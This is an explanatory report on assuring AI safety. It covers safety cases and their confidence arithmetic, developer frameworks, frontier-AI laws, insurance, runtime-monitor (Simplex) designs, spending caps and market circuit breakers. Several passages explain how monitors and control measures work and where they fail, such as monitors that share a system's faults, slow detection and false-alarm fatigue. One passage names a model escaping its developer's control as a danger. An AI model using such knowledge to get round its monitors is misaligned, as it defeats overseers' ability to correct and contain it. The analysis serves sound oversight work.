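Since May, ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its November 2026 description of the projects gives their aims but no results. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA also calls for proposals for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team will then try to break each system. These guarantees are narrow, like those that held when the helicopter was hacked.

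The Oxford grid project has produced a method for coordinating large numbers of household devices and another that lets AI data centres help steady the grid's frequency. The group doesn't claim to have a proof of safety for either.

ARIA changed course because AI advanced faster than planned and powerful models were spreading, not because a team had tried and failed to verify a grid controller. The technical idea therefore remains mostly untested. Supporters can say that better AI will make proofs easier to produce, which was always part of their argument. But ARIA is no longer funding the round that was meant to demonstrate the idea on a physical system, which would have been the best available evidence that a world model can be accurate enough outside a computer.

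## Safety cases, audits and law

Nobody has yet shown that a proof can cover an AI system's effects on something as large as a power grid. A manager who must decide now whether to let an AI agent pay invoices has some test results, the opinions of people who know the system, and perhaps a proof about one small component. A safety case organizes this evidence into an argument that other people can check. Several governments now require the largest AI developers to publish documents that resemble parts of a safety case, and some want outsiders to check them.

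### How engineers build a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition, which requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a pump in one reactor therefore doesn't cover an identical pump in another.

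A safety case begins with a claim precise enough to be proved false. Its writers split this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and keep splitting until tests, proofs or records can support each one directly. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a piece of evidence irrelevant, and they have to answer each one or admit that they can't.

Suppose a firm wants to claim that wrong payments by its invoice agent will cost it at most £6,000 a year on average. The case might look like this:

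| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets at most 1 invoice in 1,000 wrong | 3,000 test invoices without an error | The test invoices may be easier than real ones | Staff drew them at random from last year's invoices |
| A wrong payment costs at most £500 | The bank rejects larger payments from this account | The agent could pay the same invoice several times | The accounting software allows one payment per invoice |
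| The agent handles at most 12,000 invoices a year | The software stops it at that number | Someone could raise the number in a busy month | Only the finance director can, after reviewing the case |
| The agent in use is the one the firm tested | The supplier's contract fixes the version | The supplier might change the model without telling anyone | None |

If all four sub-claims are true, the agent makes at most 12,000 × 1/1,000 = 12 wrong payments a year on average. At £500 each, they cost £6,000.

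The last doubt has no good answer because a firm that uses a model over the internet can't see which version it is getting. Running 300 test invoices every week would help, but a week without errors would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 100. An honest writer records the doubt as unresolved, and the manager who signs the case decides whether to accept it. The claim also covers only the firm's own money, so it can still be true if a small supplier goes out of business because the agent wrongly held back a payment.

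### Ten claims at 95%

A case can be well organised and still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a top claim depends on ten smaller ones, all of which must be true, and an engineer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the engineer's confidence in the top claim should be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole, the engineer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each part. Cases for complex machinery can contain far more than ten claims. With 100 claims held at 99% each, confidence in the whole is about 37%.

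The 60% figure assumes that the ten claims are independent. If they all depend on the same doubt, such as whether the laboratory that ran every test is reliable, they are either all true or all false, and the engineer can remain 95% sure of the whole case. If no two of the claims could be false at once, the doubts add up and confidence falls to 50%. The ten figures alone don't show where between 50% and 95% the answer lies. They also leave out the chance that the case needed another claim that nobody wrote down.

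Confidence rises instead when independent claims back each other up, as the lift's two brakes do. So the structure of an argument can matter more than the quality of any one piece of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a form of safety case in which reviewers keep searching for doubts until they are satisfied that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This avoids giving a falsely precise percentage, but readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement about when to stop searching.

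### What AI developers do now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any such run on a frontier model continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

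Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate judgement of the risk, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. Auditors should get enough access to check the case, but only OpenAI employees can veto a run.

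The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models. OpenAI went further in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone, so it now also monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where people use them. The company considers it responsible to train these models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

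Anthropic publishes its risk judgements in the system cards that accompany its new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, and that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can read and dispute these judgements, but Anthropic both set the threshold and decided that the model was below it.

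System cards and safety cases mostly apply policies that companies wrote earlier, called frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will find, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

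Stelling and colleagues wanted each framework to state how much risk the company would accept, in terms of probability and severity. A company could then use that limit to derive rules like "if the model can do this, the safeguards must be at least this strong", and pause if it could not meet them. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable meaning, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

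The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Even a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. But that is three times the median, so much of the typical company's shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, also led the work on the risk management model behind the criteria, and other experts might choose different criteria. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could score well by copying a good policy and ignoring it, while a careful company would score badly if its policy were vague.

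### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions from the start of its design. Tests, such as bird-strike tests, are one step among many. Much work on AI safety cases instead starts when the model is finished, and concludes that the model is safe to release because its developer can't find anything wrong with it.

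This undermines the usual reason for adopting safety cases, which is their long history in dangerous industries. In those industries, engineers identify hazards, agree on an acceptable level of risk and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of use. The history is evidence for that whole practice, but not for a document written just before release.

They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking exercises. A reader also needs to know why it would fail a 51st, or fail with better tools or a human expert's help, and most of the doubt is about this missing argument.

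Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that safety cases for AI harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development, so the objection applies to the kind of case they also criticise. OpenAI's dissent report is a partial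 remedy, as long as the dissenter's career doesn't depend on the people who want the run to go ahead.

Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases, but for critical systems they want near-complete understanding, which nobody has of a large neural network. Better timing wouldn't fix this, because a team can document every step of a model's training and still not know why the model behaves as it does. They also fear that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable.

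Defenders of safety cases can answer part of this criticism. Safety cases for frontier AI typically argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. An argument about safeguards may require much less understanding of the model, because it depends mainly on the software and people around it. Arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability also requires less understanding, but this argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's reviews at each stage partly follow the practice Feakins and colleagues want. But this better process still gives far less confidence than aviation's does, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise.

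### A number that isn't evidence

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of competing AI laboratories. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 75% when the laboratories develop AI at full speed, and 40% when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Readers may come across this difference when looking for a measure of how much safety cases help.

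Gan took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgements used for illustration. Gan then sets 40% as the model's target and adjusts the value of safety research until the result matches, so citing the model as support for the 40% would be circular. Gan also represents the regime as a 12-month pause in which safety research continues, so the improvement comes from the delay and doesn't depend on whether anyone wrote a good safety case.

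The size of the fall also depends on the starting probability. The model uses cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). The regime lowers the probability from 75% to 40%, which reduces the hazard from about 1.39 to about 0.51, a cut of 63%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same proportional cut in hazard lowers it to 10%, a fall of 15 percentage points instead of 35.

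The model is still useful for its intended purpose of comparing incentives under stated assumptions. But a safety case that quoted the 40% would contain a guess that looked like a result because it had appeared in two publications.

### What the laws establish

A law can require a company to disclose what it does or to follow a process, or it can set a limit on the outcome. Existing laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure or a process.

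California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before releasing it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026). They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

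SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 doesn't require them (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Critics had also objected to SB 1047's new liability for harm and to its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025).

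*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the lighter approach as a way of gathering evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and lets the state verify their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues want California to go further by strengthening the organisations that evaluate AI and making sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

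Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must publish frameworks and report incidents, and they must also have an independent audit every year. The audit requirement is the first in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed the law.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, so it covers more models. Developers of general-purpose models above this threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.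 Under the code, each company sets, and must justify, its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Anthropic's proposed federal bill comes closest to limiting outcomes. Developers would have to test their models and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could ask a federal judge to block a model that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in the near future, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. In November 2026 it was still a private draft, and the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight, according to The Business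 Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Main requirement | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | What the company says it does, and which incidents it has reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | Disclosure and an annual audit | The same, with an outside check |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Risk assessment under a regulator's supervision | Whether the regulator accepts the company's process |
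| Anthropic's federal bill | Private draft | Testing, outside review and a power to block | Whether evaluators see one of three imminent dangers |

Even an honest audit of a company's process can establish very little if the commitments it checks are vague. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Under such wording, an auditor who finds that a company considered pausing but didn't pause has to record that it followed its framework. A company with a vague framework therefore has an easier audit than one that made definite commitments.

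### Who sets the limit and who checks it

In aviation, the regulator states how often a catastrophic failure may occur, but AI developers mostly decide this for themselves. The House of Commons business committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge their own systems against them. Its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, concludes that ministers must decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the AI Security Institute would advise ministers and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

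The committee is right that a company shouldn't decide how much risk other people must bear. But setting a limit doesn't show that anyone meets it. If ministers allowed each developer one catastrophe in a million years, no test could confirm that a developer met that limit, and the regulator would have to rely on a safety case whose weakest claims are about the model itself. A limit would still help, because reviewers could ask whether the evidence supports that figure instead of arguing about what "acceptable" means, and they might find before a release that it doesn't.

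The committee also wants the regulator to be able to require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and stop deployment. It lists the lack of such verification among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, and heard that evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. These recommendations are for a bill in the next parliamentary session and are not yet binding. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage risks. He hopes for an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

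Keeping AI evaluators independent is hard when few people have the necessary skills and the companies they evaluate pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) that evaluators' contracts with these companies can create a conflict of interest. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts until the year before Enron collapsed. Financial auditors at least have detailed accounting standards to check against.

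California began regulating AI auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for verification organisations. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to impair their objectivity. The laws don't require developers to have an audit, but an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This could encourage thorough audits or superficial ones, depending on how closely courts examine the auditor's work.

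On 18 November, Newsom proposed changing this system so that the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. The new proposals still need legislation.

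### Promises that a company can withdraw

In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could make this change because it wrote the policy. Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues had given the company's framework their highest score. A customer who had relied on the pledge or the score would have needed to check again.

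Competition makes such promises hard to keep. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all. This happens because the cautious laboratory bears the whole commercial cost of its restraint but gets only part of the benefit. That reason doesn't depend on the numbers the model assumes, though the size of the effect does.

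Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. A company that broke it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps losing the government's goodwill.

SB 53 makes some promises legally binding. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law doesn't guarantee that a current promise will still apply next year. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for each violation is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

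Companies themselves distinguish between the two kinds of commitment. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the document shows how its practices meet legal requirements, while its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. These additional practices may do more for safety, but OpenAI can withdraw them more easily.

### Paying for harm afterwards

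Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused, and insurance spreads the cost. Both can also prevent harm indirectly, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, and an insurer may charge less to a firm with a good safety case. But neither liability nor insurance is evidence that a system is safe.

Liability also stops working as an incentive when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A developer worth £50 million loses the same £50 million whether its agent causes £100 million of damage or £10 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Victims must also show who caused the harm. If two firms' agents do damage together while each follows its instructions, each firm can plausibly blame the other. SB 53 doesn't help these victims, because it gives private citizens no right to sue over breaches of its reporting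 rules.

Insurance copes badly with failures that hit many firms at once, which integration makes more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million through its AI system. Claims average £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a £20 million fund covers the claims in about 99.8% of years. If all the firms use one model with a flaw that causes every firm's loss at once, once a century on average, claims still average £10 million a year, but the full £1 billion falls due together and the fund covers only 2% of it.

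With the shared flaw, the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and might well conclude that it was charging too much. An insurer who understands this risk will raise the price, cap the total payout or exclude such losses, as home insurance commonly excludes war and nuclear accidents. A firm insured against AI losses should therefore check whether its policy covers an event that hits the insurer's other customers on the same day.

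### Many systems at once

Each of these safety cases, frameworks and audits concerns one developer or one model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident involving a frontier model. Anthropic's bill would let the government act on three kinds of danger. A bank run caused by thousands of AI agents following their customers' instructions isn't one of them, even if it cost far more than $1 billion. Thresholds based on computing power also leave out smaller models, and most of the firms that connect AI products to each other aren't frontier developers.

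The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include harm to society as a whole that can spread through the chain of companies using a model. But it requires the model's developer to assess that risk, and the developer can't see how a bank has connected the model to its payment system or which other models the bank's customers use.

California receives incident reports from every frontier developer, so it might notice the same weakness at several of them. But it would learn of the weakness only after something had gone wrong, and it would receive no report from a furniture company whose AI purchasing agent had malfunctioned.

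Financial regulation comes closest to assessing the whole system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, lets supervisors oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on. Regulators also run stress tests, asking all the large banks how they would cope with the same imagined crisis. But the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that Britain's financial regulators were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI and exposing the financial system to harm, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

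A central bank could write a modest safety case for part of the economy. Its top claim might be that if any one AI supplier failed, no more than a tenth of card payments would stop for more than an hour. The evidence would be a list of each payment company's suppliers and a drill in which the companies switched off one supplier. The case would cover the combined effect of many systems on a single service, whatever caused the failure. The bank would still have to rely on every company knowing which AI its own suppliers use.

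## Guarantees that limit the damage

A central bank can rehearse the loss of an AI supplier without knowing why the supplier might fail. Similarly, when engineers can't prove that a complicated component of a single machine will behave well, they limit what it can do when it behaves badly. Such a guarantee requires little understanding of the AI, but it depends heavily on the equipment and people around it.

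### An aircraft that overrides its pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce a design with three parts.

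The main controller does the job as well as it can, and nobody has fully verified it. In the F-16 this is the pilot, but it could be a neural network. A runtime monitor checks the main controller's actions. The backup is a simple controller that engineers can verify, and in the F-16 it performs only that one manoeuvre. Control engineers call the design the Simplex architecture. In its basic form, the computer repeats these steps many times a second:

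1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would leave the machine a moment later.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over.

If the backup can keep the machine safe at the start, it can always do so, whatever the main controller does. This is because every action that passes the check, and every action the backup takes, leaves the machine in a state from which the backup can still keep it safe. The check on the island's battery worked the same way, with the diesel generator as the backup.

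This argument assumes nothing about the main controller, so it remains valid when a company replaces one AI model with another, whereas tests of the old model have to be redone on the new one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the design for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models. The paper describes this as separating capability from authority, because the AI can propose anything but its proposals take effect only while the safety conditions hold.

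Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup's escape plans during operation instead. The computer accepts a plan only if it passes the check. If the next plan fails, the computer follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

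### Recognising danger in time

A machine can be undamaged and already impossible to save. If a car brakes at a rate a and a wall is a distance d ahead, the car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

v ≤ √(2ad)

If a car can brake at a = 8 metres per second squared and has d = 36 metres in which to stop, its speed limit is 24 metres per second, or about 86 km/h. At 95 km/h, the car can no longer stop in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *Certified Control* (2021) uses "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. The monitor has to act before the machine leaves this region. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the limit falls to about 73 km/h.

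Similarly, if a fund's trading agent has bought shares that take two hours to sell, a monitor that triggers only when losses reach the fund's limit will be about two hours too late. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended, and a monitor that slow would not have limited any of the damage.

A safety system that acts earlier causes more false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out how late the system could act, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They did not count a rescue as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

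AI agents do so many tasks that even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. Suppose a firm's agent does 10 million tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous, and the monitor catches all ten but also blocks one in 1,000 harmless tasks. The firm's staff then receive about 10,000 alarms a day, only ten of them real. They will probably start approving blocked tasks without checking them.

### A monitor that can't make the same mistake

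The monitor must also not share the main system's faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is hard for self-driving cars because, if the software that interprets the cameras misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same software will also treat the road as clear. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that received those classifications would have had the same problem.

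A drone that has to stay inside a set area is easier to guard, because an ordinary navigation system can find its position without AI. An office can get similar independence from separate records, such as the bank's ledger, which shows what left the account. A monitor that relies on an agent's own summary of its payments may repeat the agent's mistake. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect only violations that show up in the information it receives. They also warn that an alarm threshold chosen from test results is supported only by those tests, even inside a system with verified parts.

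### A thousand dollars a day

In business, the simplest limits are caps on what an agent may spend and restrictions on what it may do. If a bank pays out at most $1,000 a day from a purchasing agent's account, the owner can't lose more than that a day from the account, even if the agent is incompetent or a criminal has taken control of it. This guarantee assumes that the bank's software enforces the cap and that the agent can't raise the cap or use another account.

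It also covers only direct losses. An agent that spends nothing can still delete customer records or sign a contract worth $1 million, so the firm needs separate limits on those actions.

If a million agents run on one model with the same flaw, they can lose

1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion a day

without breaking a single cap. Each owner sees a loss of $1,000, which is annoying but hardly an emergency. A limit on each agent therefore needs a second limit on the total.

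Suppose a payment network stops every agent that uses a particular model once suspicious payments by those agents reach $50 million. If the agents make $1 billion of such payments evenly over 24 hours, they reach the limit after 72 minutes. If they make them evenly over one minute, they reach it in three seconds, and every further ten seconds of delay lets through about $167 million more. The network would also have to know which model each paying agent uses. Payment networks see the payments, and model suppliers know who uses their models, but normally neither has both sets of information.

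### Staged release and several suppliers

A supplier can limit the total loss by starting small. If it first releases 1,000 agents, each capped at $1,000 a day, a flaw costs at most $1 million a day while the supplier looks for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule for how quickly to expand a system's use. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. An AI supplier that doubles its total hours at each stage should therefore expect a failure in about half the stages, and must be able to tolerate one. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no faults, they could expect about 10n more hours without a failure. 10,000 hours of testing could then justify 100,000 hours of early service, which would in turn justify more. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can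 have such confidence in a system based on machine learning.

Staged release also misses flaws with rare triggers. A flaw that appears on one day in 1,000 has a 3% chance of showing up in a 30-day trial.

Customers can also divide their business among several suppliers. If the million agents run on five models with different flaws, one flaw can cost at most $200 million a day. If each model is as reliable as the single model was, the average loss stays the same, because failures are smaller but more frequent. As with the 100 firms, dividing the business helps where one firm can stand in for another, provided the models fail independently. If one of the five suppliers goes down and its customers move to the other four, each has to handle 25% more work and may go down too if it lacks spare capacity.

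### How stock markets stop themselves

Stock exchanges already halt trading when the market as a whole falls sharply. American exchanges introduced these halts, called market-wide circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Other rules pause trading in single shares. A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling, correct errors and decide whether to buy.

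These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though its members included the exchanges that run the breakers. The halts didn't stop prices from falling, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down.

Economists worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, and so cause the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that this can happen in a mathematical model of a market. In a later model, Hui Chen and colleagues also found that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

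China may have seen this effect in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. After the first halt, anyone still holding shares had good reason to sell before the second. Both halts occurred on the breaker's first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the breaker. Prices might have fallen anyway, and economists can't observe what would have happened without the breaker. The evidence suggests that the thresholds matter at least as much as having a breaker.

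In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden suggested that simulations such as Project Logos could help explore several remedies for AI trading. One was guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose building them yet, and said that trading firms seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In April the Bank had rejected the Treasury Committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

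Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, so they would work the same way if AI agents were selling. An additional switch for agents alone could act earlier, before prices had fallen 7%. But it would have to tell agents' orders from people's, and if agents were also doing most of the buying, switching them off could make the fall worse.

### Harm that triggers no alarm

Circuit breakers work best against sudden failures and can miss small errors that add up. If an agent overpays every invoice by 0.5%, no single payment looks odd, but a firm that buys $20 million of goods a year loses about $100,000. If the quality of a service drops by 0.1% a day, an alarm that compares each day with the day before won't go off, but after a year the service will be about 31% worse.

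Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a second layer of monitoring for problems that develop slowly. For a self-driving car, the vital claim might be that it never hits a pedestrian, and a lesser claim that it stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. Frequent breaches of the lesser claim would be a warning, even if nobody had been hurt. Each month, a firm could likewise compare the prices its agent pays with market prices. Someone has to choose these indicators in advance and record what is normal before the AI is introduced.

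This is much harder for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People have not agreed on how much influence would be too little, and there is no simple backup economy to switch to if an alarm sounds.

### When switching off does harm

Every design with a backup needs a safe state, which the system can stay in while somebody deals with a problem. A car can stop at the side of the road, and an aeroplane can circle. An AI agent that pays invoices can stop, because most suppliers can wait a day for their money. A safe state is harder to find for AI agents that check a bank's payments for fraud, because switching them off forces the bank to either let payments through unchecked or block them all.

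Even nuclear reactors, which have emergency stops, can be hard to shut down. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a complete shutdown may need expert operators as well as automatic systems. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors stopped automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat and the tsunami knocked out the cooling. Because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, nuclear plants usually have an intermediate system that tries to bring the reactor back within safe limits while it keeps running. A firm could similarly reduce an agent's permissions before switching it off.

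Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from bare hardware. She also asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, and cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. These arrangements would let a bank switch off a faulty system without cutting off its customers, but somebody would have to pay for equipment that is idle most of the time.

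### Doctors working without their AI

Many firms will name their own staff as the backup, which works only if the staff can still do the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after they had worked with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI points out suspicious growths on the screen.

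Researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors had performed without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the result.

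But the study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. It wasn't randomised, so the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that the extra workload might be responsible. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could be partly chance, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

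Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, and inattention would be easier to reverse. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial that used Norway's national quality register, still describes the evidence as scarce.

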